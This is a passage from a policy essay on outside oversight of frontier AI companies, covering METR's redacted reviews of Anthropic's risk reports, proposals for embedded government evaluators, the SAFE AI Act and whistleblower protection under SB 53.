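|---|---|---|---|
| February report | The report and some non-public material | Not stated in the summary | Report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| August report, section on misaligned behavior | The internal report only | Any part, or the whole review | Anthropic removed nothing |
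| Speed of AI research, August to October | Internal metrics, scores of unreleased models and staff interviews | Any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The February finding comes from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms on which Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing under those terms, perhaps because these reviewers had seen much less than METR. METR's deeper access gave it better evidence, but it also meant Anthropic had more to hide from competitors.

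METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) told readers where redactions had affected its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern if the aim is to slow the race. One answer is to show the full evidence to officials who must keep it confidential. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence.

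This episode shows how outsiders can help internal reviewers. An employee who noticed the gap between the two versions could have objected publicly only by risking her job, while METR could publish the comparison. But METR worked with the access Anthropic chose to give, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some proposals would put outside evaluators inside AI companies permanently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in September 2026 that they have access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says evaluators have begun work at Anthropic and proposes writing the practice into law. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Evaluators who could see which models were running would raise q, because they could notice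 a missing approval without waiting for a whistleblower.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted part of the outline, including a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei may be unwilling to slow down much unless his competitors do too. A 14-day wait would still give reviewers little time, since the invented developer's panel needs 20 working days for a major decision.

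The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, according to the news outlet Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for a developer to release about five major models at the pace Gomez and colleagues cite. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a law. However, the White House may respond coolly, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

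Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Toner and McCauley had also warned that AI laws could favor established companies over smaller ones. If embedded evaluators cost a developer a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be 0.02 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 10 percent for one earning $100 million. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would remove much of this disadvantage for smaller companies, but it wouldn't stop large companies from shaping the tests to suit their own methods.

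Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of Amodei's position, because Anthropic was leading the race he wanted to slow. Karpf favors regulation but asks whether the industry should police itself. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* raises a similar objection, arguing that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight and that companies under review shouldn't help design it. These are good reasons to keep Amodei from choosing the evaluators, but they aren't reasons to have no evaluators.

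Government employment would free evaluators from depending on the company for their pay and access. Their jobs could still be cut, as happened when Hegseth reduced the Pentagon's testing office. A law could set a minimum number of evaluators and require them to report to both Congress and the company's board.

Who employs an evaluator may also determine whether the law protects a reviewer who confides in them. SB 53 protects reports to a federal authority, so it would probably cover an employee who took a concern to a government evaluator. The law's list of protected recipients does not include nonprofit evaluators. Unless lawmakers add them, an employee who told one about a skipped gate might have no protection under SB 53, even if the company had given that evaluator office space.
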